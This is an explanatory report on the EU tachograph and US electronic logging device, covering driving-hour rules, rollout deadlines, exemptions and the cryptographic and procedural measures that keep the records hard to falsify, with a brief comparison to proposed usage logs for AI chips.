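# Tamper-resistant driving-time recorders required in trucks and buses

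## What are these recorders, and which vehicles must carry them?

A driving-time recorder is a device in a truck or bus that logs when the vehicle moves and who is driving it. Inspectors use the log to check whether the driver kept to legal limits on driving hours. The European Union requires a recorder called a tachograph in most heavy commercial vehicles. The United States requires a different one, the electronic logging device (ELD). In both places, the recorder is in the hands of the people whose conduct it records, namely the driver and the carrier (the company or self-employed person that operates the vehicle). Either may gain from a false log, so the EU and the US both have rules meant to make the log hard to falsify. A similar problem arises in AI governance, where some proposals would have AI chips keep usage logs, which are records of a chip's computations that someone other than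 its owner can check.

### Why the law asks for a log

Driver fatigue causes crashes, but nobody can say exactly how many, because it is hard to prove after a crash that the driver was drowsy. *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011), an impact assessment by the European Commission, the EU's executive, cites one study in which truck drivers' fatigue was the main cause of 6% of accidents, 37% of them fatal. It also cites American research in which fatigue contributed to 30 to 40% of heavy-truck crashes. These figures measure different things, since fatigue can contribute to a crash without being its main cause. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), which the assessment accompanied, estimates that fatigue crashes cost €2.8 billion a year. That figure is rough, because the Commission estimated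 €2.2 billion for trucks and then increased it by 28% to include buses.

Carriers can also profit from long hours. Staff account for 30 to 40% of a transport firm's operating costs, by the Commission's figures, so a firm whose drivers work past the limit can undercut one that obeys it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006), which sets the EU's driving limits, forbids carriers to pay by distance or by load where such pay endangers safety or encourages breaches. This reduces drivers' financial incentive to exceed the limits, but carriers can still gain when they do.

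An inspector who stops a truck has to rely on records to check the driver's hours over the past two weeks, and the older records were unreliable. American drivers filled in paper logs by hand, and nothing tied the entries to the truck's movement. Europe's analogue tachograph was better because it took readings from the gearbox and scratched them with a stylus onto a wax-coated paper disc that turned once every 24 hours. But a driver could change discs mid-shift and throw one away, or fill in a second disc for a co-driver who was not in the cab.

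### The limits

Under the 2006 regulation, a driver in the EU may drive nine hours a day, or ten hours on two days of the week. After four and a half hours of driving, the driver must take a 45-minute break, which can be split into 15 minutes and then 30. The weekly limit is 56 hours of driving, the total of four nine-hour days and two ten-hour days. The limit for any two consecutive weeks is 90 hours, so a driver who uses all 56 in one week has 34 left for the next. Drivers must also normally rest for 11 hours a day and 45 hours a week, though both periods can be shortened somewhat.

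The recorder needs a memory so that inspectors can enforce the fortnightly driving limit. The legislators wrote in the regulation's preamble that experience had shown they could enforce this limit only if roadside checks covered the whole two weeks.

In the United States, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the federal agency for truck and bus safety, limits driving time through its hours-of-service rules. A freight driver may drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty, and then needs 10 hours off. The driver must also stop driving after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 hours in eight days if the carrier operates every day of the week.

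These weekly limits are not directly comparable with Europe's, because the EU's 56 and 90 hours cover only driving (a separate directive caps total working time), while the American 60 and 70 cover all work, including loading and waiting at a dock. The 14-hour window also keeps running while the truck is parked. A US Department of Transportation press release, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering* (2026), describes a pilot program that lets drivers pause the window for between 30 minutes and three hours. For now, an American log that recorded only driving would miss much of what the rules limit.

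### The two devices

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), the current tachograph law, defines a tachograph as equipment that records a vehicle's movement, including its speed, and certain periods of its drivers' activity. Its two main parts are a motion sensor on the gearbox, which turns the rotation of a shaft into electrical pulses, and a vehicle unit in the cab, which receives the pulses, keeps the time and stores the record. The vehicle unit also has a display, a printer and two card slots, for the driver and a co-driver. Drivers identify themselves with a tachograph card, a personal chip card that keeps its own copy of their activity and goes with them from truck to truck. Carriers, workshops and inspectors hold cards with different rights; a workshop card, for example, allows its holder to calibrate the device. Digital models protect the data with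 cryptography. Smart tachographs, the generation since 2019, add satellite positioning and a radio link through which inspectors can read some data from a passing truck. The second version also logs border crossings and stops for loading and unloading.

The ELD is simpler, with no gearbox sensor of its own and no chip card. It connects to the engine's electronics to detect whether the engine is running and the truck is moving, and uses this information to keep the driver's log, called the "record of duty status" in the United States. The log divides the day into driving, on duty but not driving, off duty, and time in the sleeper berth. Drivers log in to an account and use the device through a screen, often on a phone or tablet running the vendor's app.

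Both devices log motion automatically, but when the truck is stationary they depend on what the driver enters, which is not always correct. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024), a copy of the Commission's report on enforcement in 2021 and 2022, notes that drivers often record unloading as rest. In its final rule on ELDs, the US regulator FMCSA (2015) called the devices highly effective for driving periods, but still required carriers to keep up to eight supporting documents for each day a driver is on duty, such as bills of lading, dispatch records and expense receipts, because the device alone cannot verify work other than driving.

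In the EU, the Parliament and the Council pass the law on these recorders, and the Commission adds the technical specifications. National authorities approve each model for sale after testing by bodies independent of the maker (a process called type approval). They also issue the cards, license the workshops and carry out the checks. In the US, FMCSA writes the ELD rules and keeps the list of registered devices, which vendors join by certifying their own products. Roadside inspectors, most of them state officers, use criteria from the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), the North American body of inspection agencies, to decide whether to stop a driver or vehicle from continuing.

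### How the requirement arrived

The EU has regulated tachographs since 1970. Regulation 3821/85, of December 1985, governed the analogue device for the next two decades. The 2006 driving-time regulation required a digital tachograph in every newly registered vehicle within its scope from 1 May 2006. At the end of 2010, the European Commission counted around six million vehicles with tachographs, just over 1.5 million of which had digital ones. The six million vehicles belonged to about 900,000 carriers, nearly all of them small or medium-sized. Under a treaty known as the AETR, 22 countries outside the EU have also required digital tachographs in new vehicles on international routes since June 2010.

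A rule that applies only to new vehicles takes effect slowly. Europe registers about 400,000 new commercial vehicles a year, so a fleet of six million takes some 15 years to turn over. Later enforcement figures fit this estimate. According to EU Monitor, 83% of the vehicles checked at the roadside in 2021 and 2022 had a digital tachograph, about 15 years after the device became compulsory, up from 74% in the previous two years. Inspectors chose which vehicles to stop, so the share in the whole fleet may differ.

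The smart tachograph followed in new vehicles from 15 June 2019, and its second version from 21 August 2023. Some doubted that manufacturers could supply enough units of the second version. Scotting (2023), in *EU – Grace Period for Smart Tacho II Proposed*, reported for Britain's Road Haulage Association that the Commission had therefore proposed allowing member states to let operators register new trucks without it until the end of 2023, provided that they fitted it by 18 August 2025.

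The United States kept electronic recorders voluntary for much longer. In 1988 regulators allowed carriers to use automatic on-board recorders in place of paper logs. FMCSA issued a rule on electronic recorders in April 2010, but a federal appeals court threw it out in August 2011. Congress then wrote the mandate into a 2012 transport law, MAP-21, and FMCSA published the final rule in December 2015. Carriers had until 18 December 2017 to install ELDs, about 32 years after Regulation 3821/85 was adopted. Those that already used the older automatic recorders could keep them until December 2019.

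### Old trucks and small vans in Europe

EU tachograph rules cover goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes, including any trailer, and vehicles built to carry more than nine people including the driver. The 2006 regulation exempts, among others, buses on regular routes of up to 50 kilometres, vehicles with a top authorised speed of 40 kilometres an hour, and those of the armed forces, police and fire services. Member states may also exempt vehicles such as farm vehicles within 100 kilometres of base, refuse trucks and circus transport.

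For a long time, older vehicles within the scope could keep the generation of tachograph they were originally fitted with. In a 2020 reform, the European Parliament and Council ordered carriers to replace older tachographs with version 2 of the smart model in any vehicle that operates outside its country of registration. *Smart tachograph 2*, a guide from Ireland's Road Safety Authority, lists the deadlines.

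| Vehicle | First registered | Version 2 compulsory for work abroad from |
|---|---|---|
| With an analogue or ordinary digital tachograph | Before 15 June 2019 | 31 December 2024 |
| With a smart tachograph, version 1 | 15 June 2019 to 20 August 2023 | 18 August 2025 |
| Van of more than 2.5 and up to 3.5 tonnes, carrying goods for payment | Any date | 1 July 2026 |

A truck that never leaves its home country may keep its existing recorder. An old analogue device can therefore still be legal in domestic haulage, but the truck would be in breach if it crossed the border.

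The European Commission never published an exact count of the vehicles that needed a new recorder. Its March 2024 note to member states, *Retrofit of smart tachograph v2*, puts the number at several hundred thousand for the first deadline and several hundred thousand more for the second. National figures make these estimates plausible. The International Road Transport Union (IRU), an industry association, surveyed its members that year and reported 90,000 vehicles to refit in the Netherlands and about 100,000 in Czechia (IRU, 2024).

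Refitting started late. Tachographs must be inspected at least every two years, and the Commission estimated that nearly 80% of the vehicles could get the new unit at a visit they had to make anyway. Operators mostly did not use those visits to refit. By April 2024, halfway to the first deadline, Dutch workshops had refitted about 7,000 vehicles, or 8% of the total. Some trucks spent several days in the workshop because the new unit failed to communicate with the vehicle, and several of the association's members suspended refitting.

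Extending the rules to vans was a bigger step, because most van drivers had never used a tachograph. Since 1 July 2026, the driving limits and the version 2 tachograph have applied to vans above 2.5 tonnes in international transport, according to the European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles*. They also apply to cabotage, which is domestic haulage by a carrier from another country, but not to vans that operate only in their home country. CORTE's *How to assess the obligation to fit a tachograph in LCVs*, a guide that draws on the practice of enforcement bodies, says the same duty applies to journeys in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

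The number of vans affected is uncertain. IRU's *New rules for light commercial vehicles* (2025) found no public data, only estimates ranging from 300,000 to between two and three million. newmobility.news' *Europe makes tachographs mandatory for cross-border vans* (2026) gives 1.5 to 3 million and attributes the figure to the European Labour Authority. At the same outlet's price of €3,500 to €4,700 per van, the total cost could be from about €1 billion to €14 billion.

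Some of the spread may come from confusion about who is covered. The outlet's example is a plumber from Ghent who drives to a Dutch customer twice a week with his tools. But the European Labour Authority's *ELA launches “Light vehicles. Big changes” campaign ahead of 2026 rules* limits the duty to transport "for hire or reward", and nobody pays the plumber to carry tools, so he probably isn't covered. Counts that include tradespeople like him will be far too high.

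Many operators who were clearly covered by the rule were not ready either. Before the deadline, IRU found that 88% of the van fleet in its survey still needed the device. Respondents blamed scarce workshop slots, cost and technical compatibility more than ignorance of the rule. There was no general grace period this time. After the deadline, trans.iNFO, a transport news site, reported a Kienzle Automotive survey in which more than a third of affected operators had not finished fitting the device and 15.6% had done nothing. Kienzle works in the tachograph trade and benefits when operators feel urgency, but its result is consistent with IRU's.

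### Who is exempt in the United States

In the United States, the requirement to use an electronic logging device (ELD) depends more on the driver's record-keeping duties than on the vehicle. It applies to most drivers who must keep a record of duty status, generally those driving commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Drivers who do not have to keep that record, mainly short-haul drivers who start and finish at the same base and whose carrier keeps time cards for them, do not need an ELD. FMCSA set out in 2015 that three other groups must keep a log but may do so on paper: drivers who need a log on no more than eight days in any 30, drivers delivering the vehicle they are driving, and drivers of vehicles from before model year 2000.

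FMCSA's cost tables allow a rough estimate of the size of the short-haul group. The agency estimated the mandate's cost both for every driver under the hours-of-service rules and for only those who keep a record of duty status. New devices would have cost $1,348 million a year in the first case and $1,042 million in the second, or 23% less. If a device costs about the same whoever uses it, the time-card exemption exempted about 23% of the drivers who would otherwise have needed a new one. The number of crashes the agency expected to prevent fell by 17%, from 2,217 a year to 1,844. On these estimates, leaving the group out was sensible because it accounted for a larger share of the cost than of the crashes prevented.

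The pre-2000 exemption exists because an ELD needs an electronic connection to the engine, which is difficult to make on old engines. FreightWaves' *ELD “clarification” will hold down costs for some truckers* quotes an editor at the compliance firm J. J. Keller who put the cost of the connection at up to $10,000. In Overdrive's *The cost of pre-2000 ELD regulatory indecision*, an FMCSA spokesman acknowledged that such vehicles could be equipped within the rule, but said the exemption was meant to spare owners an expensive job.

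This exemption can outlast the old trucks themselves because it also covers newer trucks with old engines. The 2015 text referred to the age of the vehicle, but FMCSA later changed its guidance so that the age of the engine decides. Some owners run "gliders", new truck chassis with older engines, which had become popular partly because they avoid the cost and complexity of modern emissions controls. A truck with a nearly new cab and frame can therefore stay on paper logs, which gives owners who dislike ELDs another reason to keep an old engine running. In May 2026 the US Department of Transportation listed the reaffirmed exemption among the year's achievements for truckers, but gave no count of the trucks it covers.

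Industry groups continue to request wider exemptions. FMCSA (2020) turned down the Small Business in Transportation Coalition for a second time, after first refusing it in July 2019. In February 2026 the agency invited comments on a far broader request. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Device Requirements* describes an application from the Federation of Professional Truckers to let professional drivers choose between an ELD and a manual log, which would in effect make the device voluntary again. FMCSA does grant narrower requests. On 26 May 2026, it waived both the driving limits and the ELD requirement for carriers of fertilizer, according to CVSA's *Regulatory Update* (2026).

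## How does an EU tachograph protect its record?

An EU tachograph measures distance from electrical pulses sent by a motion sensor. As the truck moves, a toothed ring turns in the gearbox or inside the sensor, and each passing tooth slightly disturbs a magnetic field. In most sensors, a Hall-effect detector, which senses magnetic fields without touching the ring, turns these disturbances into pulses. *Cryptographic security mechanisms of the next generation digital tachograph system* (Colak, Bishop and colleagues, 2012), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes this arrangement. A four-wire cable carries the pulses to the vehicle unit in the cab and supplies the sensor with power.

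### From pulses to kilometres

The vehicle unit needs a setting for how many pulses make a kilometre. The number depends on the gearbox and tyres, so a workshop determines it for each vehicle and stores it in the unit. This is called calibration. The technical rules for smart tachographs are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), mostly in Annex IC. It uses *w* for the number of pulses the vehicle produces per kilometre and *k* for the number the unit counts as a kilometre. The two should match.

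Suppose that a truck travelling at 90 kilometres an hour produces 8,000 pulses per kilometre. If a workshop had set the constant *k* to 10,000 pulses per kilometre, the unit would record each kilometre as 800 metres and the speed as 72 kilometres an hour. Encryption would not reveal the error, because every pulse would be genuine.

The pulses travel unencrypted, so somebody could add or block pulses along the cable. The sensor and the vehicle unit therefore each keep a count. From time to time the unit sends the sensor a random number, and the sensor must return that number and its own pulse count, encrypted with a key that only these two devices share. If both values are right, they confirm that the unit is connected to the right sensor and that the cable has neither lost nor gained a pulse. An attacker could not reuse an old reply, because the random number changes each time. Each check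 covers only the total since the previous one, so an attacker could in principle shift pulses in time between two checks, but could not change the distance.

The vehicle unit stores the speed for every second of the last 24 hours, so the kilometre in the example produces 40 readings. It assigns driving to the person whose card is in the driver's slot, and records driving even if the slot is empty. It also stores the odometer reading every midnight, each insertion and withdrawal of a card, and a list of "events", such as power cuts, that may indicate fraud.

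### How a workshop pairs the sensor with the vehicle unit

The sensor and the vehicle unit get their shared key when a workshop pairs them. Pairing requires a workshop card, because the card holds half of a secret that the vehicle unit needs.

The European root authority, a Commission body, generates two random keys. Manufacturers put one of them, KM-VU, into every vehicle unit, and national authorities have the other, KM-WC, put into every workshop card. When a fitter inserts the card, the unit combines the two into a master key:

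KM = KM-VU XOR KM-WC

XOR compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree. If the two keys began with 1010 and 0110, the master key would begin with 1100. Someone who had only one of the two keys would learn nothing about the master key, since the other could be any string. The unit also XORs the master key with a published constant to derive an identification key.

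The sensor never stores the master key. Its manufacturer gives it a serial number and a random pairing key of its own, and sends both to the national authority. The authority encrypts the serial number with the identification key and the pairing key with the master key. The manufacturer then stores the encrypted versions in the sensor next to the plain ones. Under *Common Security Mechanisms*, the regulation's appendix on cryptography (Appendix 11), pairing then proceeds as follows:

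1. The vehicle unit asks the sensor for its serial number, encrypts it with the identification key and sends it back.
2. The sensor compares the result with the encrypted serial number that it has held since manufacture. A match proves that the unit has the right key, and the sensor replies with its encrypted pairing key.
3. The unit decrypts the pairing key with the master key. It then creates a random session key, encrypts it with the pairing key and sends it to the sensor.
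4. The unit sends some pairing information, also encrypted with the pairing key. The sensor decrypts it, encrypts it again with the session key and returns it.
5. If the unit gets back the information it sent, it accepts the sensor.

After pairing, the sensor encrypts its pulse counts with the session key until the next pairing, up to two years later. It permanently stores the details of its first pairing and overwrites only those of the most recent one.

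If a driver swapped in a second sensor, even a genuine one from another truck, it would fail at the next count because it would not have the session key. The driver would need a workshop card to pair it. A home-made sensor would fail even with the card, because it would have no pairing key encrypted by a national authority. It could send an invented string at step 2, but the vehicle unit would decrypt this into a key that the sensor's builder could not predict, so the sensor could not read the session key.

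A weakness of the scheme is that many devices hold the same secrets. Every vehicle unit of one key generation contains the same KM-VU, and every workshop card the same KM-WC. Anyone who extracted one key from a single unit and the other from a single card could compute the master key for all of Europe and use it to build sensors that pass the pairing test. The root authority replaces the master key only every 17 years, so a theft could do damage for a long time.

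### Certificates, from the European root to the card

Vehicle units cannot recognise cards in the same way, because many drivers from many countries may use their cards in one truck, and no workshop could pair them all in advance. Units and cards use public-key cryptography instead. Each device has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a mathematically related public key, which anyone may know. The device can use its private key to compute a signature for a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the data, but cannot produce a valid signature for different data.

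The checker must also be sure who owns the public key. Each device therefore carries a certificate, a short file that contains the device's public key, identity and equipment type, along with an expiry date. An authority signs the certificate, and a higher authority signs a certificate for that authority's key.

Certificates are signed in a three-level hierarchy. The European Root Certification Authority, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre runs from Ispra in Italy, signs the certificates of national authorities, and these sign the certificates of individual vehicle units and cards. A vehicle unit made in France can therefore accept a Polish driver's card without having the Polish authority's certificate stored in advance. It reads that certificate from the card and checks it with the root's public key, which the unit's manufacturer installed. It then uses the Polish authority's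 public key to check the card's own certificate. If either check fails, the unit ignores the card.

A careless national authority could give valid certificates to the wrong people, and vehicle units across Europe would accept them. The root authority therefore reviews each country's certificate policy before providing any services. The Joint Research Centre's letter *Approval NL Policy digital and smart tachographs*, for instance, approved the Dutch policy of February 2025 after such a review. Under a 2009 memorandum, the root authority also serves non-EU countries that belong to the AETR treaty.

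Each signing authority's certificate must remain valid until the last certificate signed with its key expires. A vehicle unit's certificate lasts 15 years and three months, which covers 15 years of service and three more months for the carrier to download the data. A national authority signs with the same key for two years, so its certificate has to last 17 years and three months. The root authority signs with the same key for 17 years, so its certificate has to last 34 years and three months. Before it creates a new root key, the root authority must assess how strong the key needs to be to stay secure for 34 years.

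Nobody may renew a vehicle unit's keys in the field, so when they expire, the carrier has to replace the unit or have the manufacturer refurbish it.

### The driver's copy and the signed file

When a driver inserts a card, the card and the vehicle unit first check each other's certificates. An impostor could copy a certificate, since certificates are not secret, so each device must also prove that it has the matching private key. The card sends the unit a random number, which the unit signs. The two devices then compute a pair of session keys that an eavesdropper could not work out. The card uses one key to compute a checksum, which the unit verifies.

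Every later message in the session carries a checksum of this kind, so a device wired between the card and the slot could not alter a message undetected. The card and the tachograph start a new session after at most 240 commands.

A card has no running clock, so it cannot easily check whether a certificate has expired. A new card uses its issue date as the current date. It moves the current date forward whenever it receives an authentic certificate with a later start date, provided the certificate comes from a source it may trust for the time.

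During a session, the vehicle unit writes the driver's activity to the driver card as well as to its own record. According to Colak and colleagues, a first-generation card holds at least 28 days of activity. To hide a kilometre of driving, someone would have to change both records.

Carriers copy the data from vehicle units and cards to their own computers, leaving the original data in place. The device that holds the data signs it in blocks during the download, and the file includes the certificates needed to check the signatures. The data is not encrypted, so the carrier's software can read it directly, but changing even one minute of driving would make a signature invalid. An inspector can check the signatures with a control card or with software that holds the root certificates. *Common Security Mechanisms* contains no rule on what an inspector or carrier should do if a signature is invalid,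 which leaves the consequences to enforcement.

The signature protects the data only from the download onwards. Until then, the record's safety depends on the security of the vehicle unit's hardware and software, so independent laboratories test both before a model goes on sale.

### What changed between the generations

The first digital tachographs used most of the procedures described so far, but with weaker cryptography. The Commission replaced all the algorithms for the smart tachograph and planned for later replacements.

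| | First generation (from 2006) | Second generation (from 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and certificates | RSA, 1,024-bit keys | Elliptic curves, 256 to 521 bits |
| Hash function, which condenses data before signing | SHA-1 | SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512 |
| Sensor pairing and protected messages | Triple DES, 112 effective bits | AES, 128 to 256 bits |
| Keys of a vehicle unit | One pair for all purposes | Separate pairs for authentication and signing |
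| European root key | One, with no planned replacement | A new one every 17 years |

By 2012 the first-generation algorithms were weaker than the tachograph's own security certification required. Colak and colleagues cited forecasts that academics with substantial computing power could break a 1,024-bit RSA key around 2016. Under Germany's guideline on digital signatures, such keys counted as highly secure only until the end of 2007. Certifiers still approved new tachographs as an exception, reasoning that nobody had defeated the mechanisms in practice and that the tachograph was a closed system, less exposed to attack than an open one. Longer RSA keys would have helped for a while but slowed the cards down. Elliptic curves give the same strength with much shorter keys.

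The root authority can also replace the root key for second-generation tachographs while older equipment keeps working. When it creates a new root key, it uses the old one to sign a "link certificate" for the new key. A vehicle unit that holds only the old root key can then verify the new one and accept cards issued under it.

First-generation cryptography is still in use because it applies whenever either of two communicating devices is first-generation. The last first-generation driver cards should have expired by mid-2024, five years after their successors arrived, but every newer card also contains first-generation keys so that it works in the older vehicle units still on the road. However, a second-generation vehicle unit cannot pair with a first-generation sensor, and it rejects first-generation workshop cards.

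### Who can read or change what

The vehicle unit works in one of four modes, depending on the card in the slot.

| Card | Holder | Validity | Main rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver card | One named driver | 5 years | Record the driver's activity and enter work or rest by hand; download the card |
| Company card | A carrier | 5 years | Display, print and download the data that the carrier has locked; manage those locks |
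| Workshop card | A fitter at an approved workshop | 1 year | Activate, test and calibrate the tachograph; pair the sensor; set the clock; download |
| Control card | An inspection authority | 2 years | Read, print and download data from the vehicle unit and driver cards; check the calibration |

The company lock prevents one carrier from accessing another's data, for example after a carrier sells a truck or returns it to a hire firm. When only a driver card is inserted, the unit hides the names of people whose cards are not inserted. If someone inserts two professional cards of different types, such as a workshop card and a control card, the unit goes back to its ordinary mode, in which neither card has its special rights.

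Annex IC lists no function for editing driving that the unit has already recorded, so even a workshop card offers no regular way to do it. But a fitter with a workshop card can recalibrate the unit, which changes how it measures all future driving. Authorities post the card's PIN to the individual fitter, and the vehicle unit stores the date, time and workshop of the last five calibrations.

### Satellite positions

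Until 2019, tachographs relied mainly on pulses from the gearbox as evidence of a journey. The smart tachograph adds a satellite receiver, either inside the vehicle unit or in a separate box that a workshop must couple to the unit cryptographically. The European Commission requires the receiver to work with Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but lets manufacturers support other systems too.

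The first version records the vehicle's position at the start and end of each daily work period and after every three hours of accumulated driving. The three hours are counted per vehicle, so a change of driver does not reset the count. The tachograph therefore stores a few positions a day rather than a continuous track.

The second version followed from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/1054* (2020), and the Commission set out its technical details in Implementing Regulation 2021/1228. Drivers with older tachographs have to stop after crossing a border and enter the country by hand. The new unit detects the crossing automatically and stores the countries, position, time, odometer reading and driver's card number. It also stores a position for each loading or unloading stop.

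The satellites also supply the time. The unit corrects its clock automatically every three to seven days, but never by more than the clock could have drifted, so a false time signal can shift it only slightly. Satellite data gives the unit a second measure of the truck's motion, which it can compare with the sensor's pulses.

A tachograph's position record is reliable only if the satellite signal is genuine. A transmitter near the truck can imitate satellites and make the receiver calculate a false position, an attack known as spoofing. Galileo now offers a defence called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), in which the satellites' navigation messages carry a digital signature. *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026) explains that the receiver needs only public key material to check the signature. The receiver therefore holds no secret that a truck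 owner could extract, though it must prevent anyone from replacing the stored key material.

### Two years without authentication

The Commission made OSNMA compulsory for version 2 in July 2021, when the technology was barely working. The European Space Agency dates the first authenticated position fix to that year. Public testing began on 15 November 2021, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, and was still under way when version 2 became compulsory in new vehicles on 21 August 2023.

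Three months before that date, the European Commission adopted a workaround in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980* (2023). It allowed "transitional" tachographs, built for the test signal, which would ignore the operational signal until they received a software update. Until then, they treat every valid position from the receiver as authentic, but they still log jamming and certain other attacks that the receiver detects by consistency checks.

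A transitional unit flags each stored position as "assumed" to be authenticated, and its printouts carry a matching symbol. In practice, the symbol means that nobody has checked whether the position is authentic. Enforcers can also look up the unit's software version in the list of transitional versions that the Commission must publish.

Galileo's authentication service became operational on 24 July 2025, 23 months after version 2 became compulsory. The 2023 regulation allowed newly registered vehicles to carry transitional units for another five months. Since 24 December 2025, new trucks and buses have had to use the operational service, as the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) confirms.

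Trucks refitted by the first deadline, 31 December 2024, received their units before the service was operational, so they check signatures only if they have since had a software update. In 2023 the Commission expected the update to need no new hardware, but left open whether to make it compulsory.

The EU Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA), which operates the service, expects almost all heavy goods vehicles to use it by 2028. That looks optimistic for the whole fleet, because older recorders disappear slowly from domestic haulage. The forecast is more plausible for new vehicles or those in international transport.

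Galileo's authentication service does not fully protect even a fully updated unit. The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges that the service helps receivers to recognise false navigation data but neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming. EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations* therefore goes too far in describing the authenticated data as "tamper-proof". At present the signature covers the content of Galileo's messages but not the ranging signal, whose arrival time the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. An attacker who rebroadcast genuine messages with a small delay could therefore, in principle, still mislead a receiver. EUSPA plans to authenticate the ranging signal and GPS navigation data as well.

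Software updates are a risk because a tachograph running false software could record anything. The Joint Research Centre's *Common Criteria Protection Profile Digital Tachograph* (2017) lists the security requirements for the motion sensor. Manufacturers may choose whether to allow updates to the sensor, but a sensor that allows them must accept only authorised ones.

### What the design takes for granted

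The same document lists disconnection from the gearbox as one of the threats to a sensor. A disconnected sensor would send a correctly encrypted report that the truck was standing still. The same is true of a sensor exposed to a false magnetic field. Cryptography protects the data only after the sensor has measured the motion, so the Joint Research Centre relies on seals that show whether someone has moved the sensor, and on people who inspect the seals. Later versions of the tachograph also compare the sensor's pulses with an independent source of motion data.

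The design offers little protection against a dishonest workshop. The Joint Research Centre assumes that member states approve and regularly check "trusted" fitters, and warns that the sensor may not work securely if its assumptions fail. A fitter with a valid card could enter a false calibration, and the vehicle unit would then sign false distances with a genuine key. The stored calibration data would still show which workshop had done it.

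The last assumption is that the person who inserts a driver card is its owner. The check at insertion proves only that the card is genuine. A driver who has run out of hours could keep driving with a colleague's card, and the tachograph would record the colleague as driving. Authorities issue only one card per driver, which makes it harder to obtain a spare. But they also replace lost and stolen cards, and in Annex IC the Commission concedes that every replacement creates a risk of two valid cards for the same person.

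## How does a US electronic logging device protect its record?

An ELD gets its motion data from the truck's engine control module, which tracks speed, distance and running time and broadcasts them on the vehicle's internal network. Appendix A to FMCSA's 2015 rule, the technical standard that every ELD must meet, requires this link in vehicles of model year 2000 or later that have a control module. It does not require anything like the pairing of an EU motion sensor with its vehicle unit, so the module need not prove its identity, and the ELD may accept any message in the right format.

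In a vehicle without a control module, the ELD may use other sources if they give the speed to within 3 miles an hour and the day's distance to within 10%. It may not take the speed from satellite positioning, so the position remains separate evidence about the journey.

The ELD must be working within a minute of the engine receiving power and must stay on as long as the engine does. At every engine start and shutdown, it records the odometer reading and the engine's total running hours. The engine's computer keeps counting even if someone unplugs the ELD, so these readings can reveal unrecorded driving. If the odometer was at 210,400 miles at the last recorded shutdown and 210,520 at the next start, the truck covered 120 miles that are missing from the log.

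### How the log switches to driving

Once the truck exceeds a set speed of at most 5 miles an hour, the ELD automatically changes the driver's status to driving. The truck counts as stopped after three seconds at 0 miles an hour, but the status does not change yet, so a brief stop at a red light is still logged as driving. After five minutes without movement, the ELD prompts the driver to confirm the driving status. If nobody responds within a minute, it switches the status to "on duty, not driving".

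FMCSA forbids any other automatic change of status. For example, an ELD may not put a driver off duty by itself, even if the truck has been parked all night. A driver who forgets to log off therefore appears to have worked too long, which gives them a reason to correct the entry.

Drivers can move a truck without logging driving time in two situations, personal use and "yard moves" around a depot. The carrier must first enable these options for the individual driver, and the driver must select one before setting off and type a reason. The ELD then logs personal use as off duty and a yard move as on duty but not driving. A yard move ends when the engine is switched off, while personal use can continue after a restart if the driver confirms it. The device cannot verify that a trip is personal, so the log depends on the driver's word even while the truck is moving.

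Each change of status creates an entry with the date, time, position, and the miles and engine hours since the engine started. On a long drive, the ELD adds an intermediate entry whenever an hour has passed without one. Four hours of uninterrupted driving thus produce about five entries, while an EU tachograph would store 14,400 speed readings in that time. The US standard does not require a record of speed, but an inspector can calculate the average speed between two entries from their miles and times.

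The recorded position is also fairly coarse. An ELD must be able to get a valid position at least once every 5 miles, but it stores one only when it makes certain entries. It rounds the coordinates to a hundredth of a degree, which FMCSA says is accurate to about a mile. During personal use, it rounds them to a tenth of a degree, or roughly a 10-mile radius, and leaves the miles and engine hours blank to protect the driver's privacy. It still records both totals when the engine starts or stops, so an inspector can often work out how far the truck went on a private trip, though not exactly where.

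### Driving with nobody logged in

The carrier creates each driver's account, enters the driver's licence number and the state that issued it, and must make sure the licence is valid and belongs to that driver. An ELD must refuse a second driver account for the same licence at the same carrier. But the standard does not require the ELD to check the number with the state, so this safeguard depends on the carrier entering a real licence number.

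A driver with no legal driving hours left might log out and keep driving. As soon as the truck moves, the ELD displays a warning and records the driving under an account named "Unidentified Driver". It accepts no other input until someone logs in.

The next driver to log in sees the unassigned time and must either accept it or declare that it belongs to someone else. The carrier must then assign any remaining time to the right driver or add a note explaining it, and must keep the records for six months. At an inspection, the ELD must show any unidentified driving from that day and the previous seven days in a separate report. If a driver logs out, the journey is therefore still recorded without the driver's name, and inspectors can ask the carrier who was driving.

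### Who may change the log

Drivers forget to press buttons, so the log has to allow corrections. A driver may edit entries or add missing ones, but must attach a note of at least four characters. The carrier's staff may only propose changes, and only after the driver has submitted the log. The driver accepts or rejects each proposal. At the end of each day, the driver certifies that the log is "true and correct", and must certify it again after any later edit. The carrier may not coerce a driver into certifying a false log.

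Nobody may edit the ELD's hourly entries, log-ins and log-outs, engine starts and shutdowns, or malfunction records, and nobody may shorten the driving time it recorded automatically. The 11-hour driving limit depends on that time, so if drivers could reduce it afterwards, the log would be little better than the paper one it replaced.

Driving time can still move from one person to another in two cases. A driver can accept unidentified driving, and two drivers who share a truck can correct a mix-up if each one's log names the other as co-driver for that period and both confirm the change.

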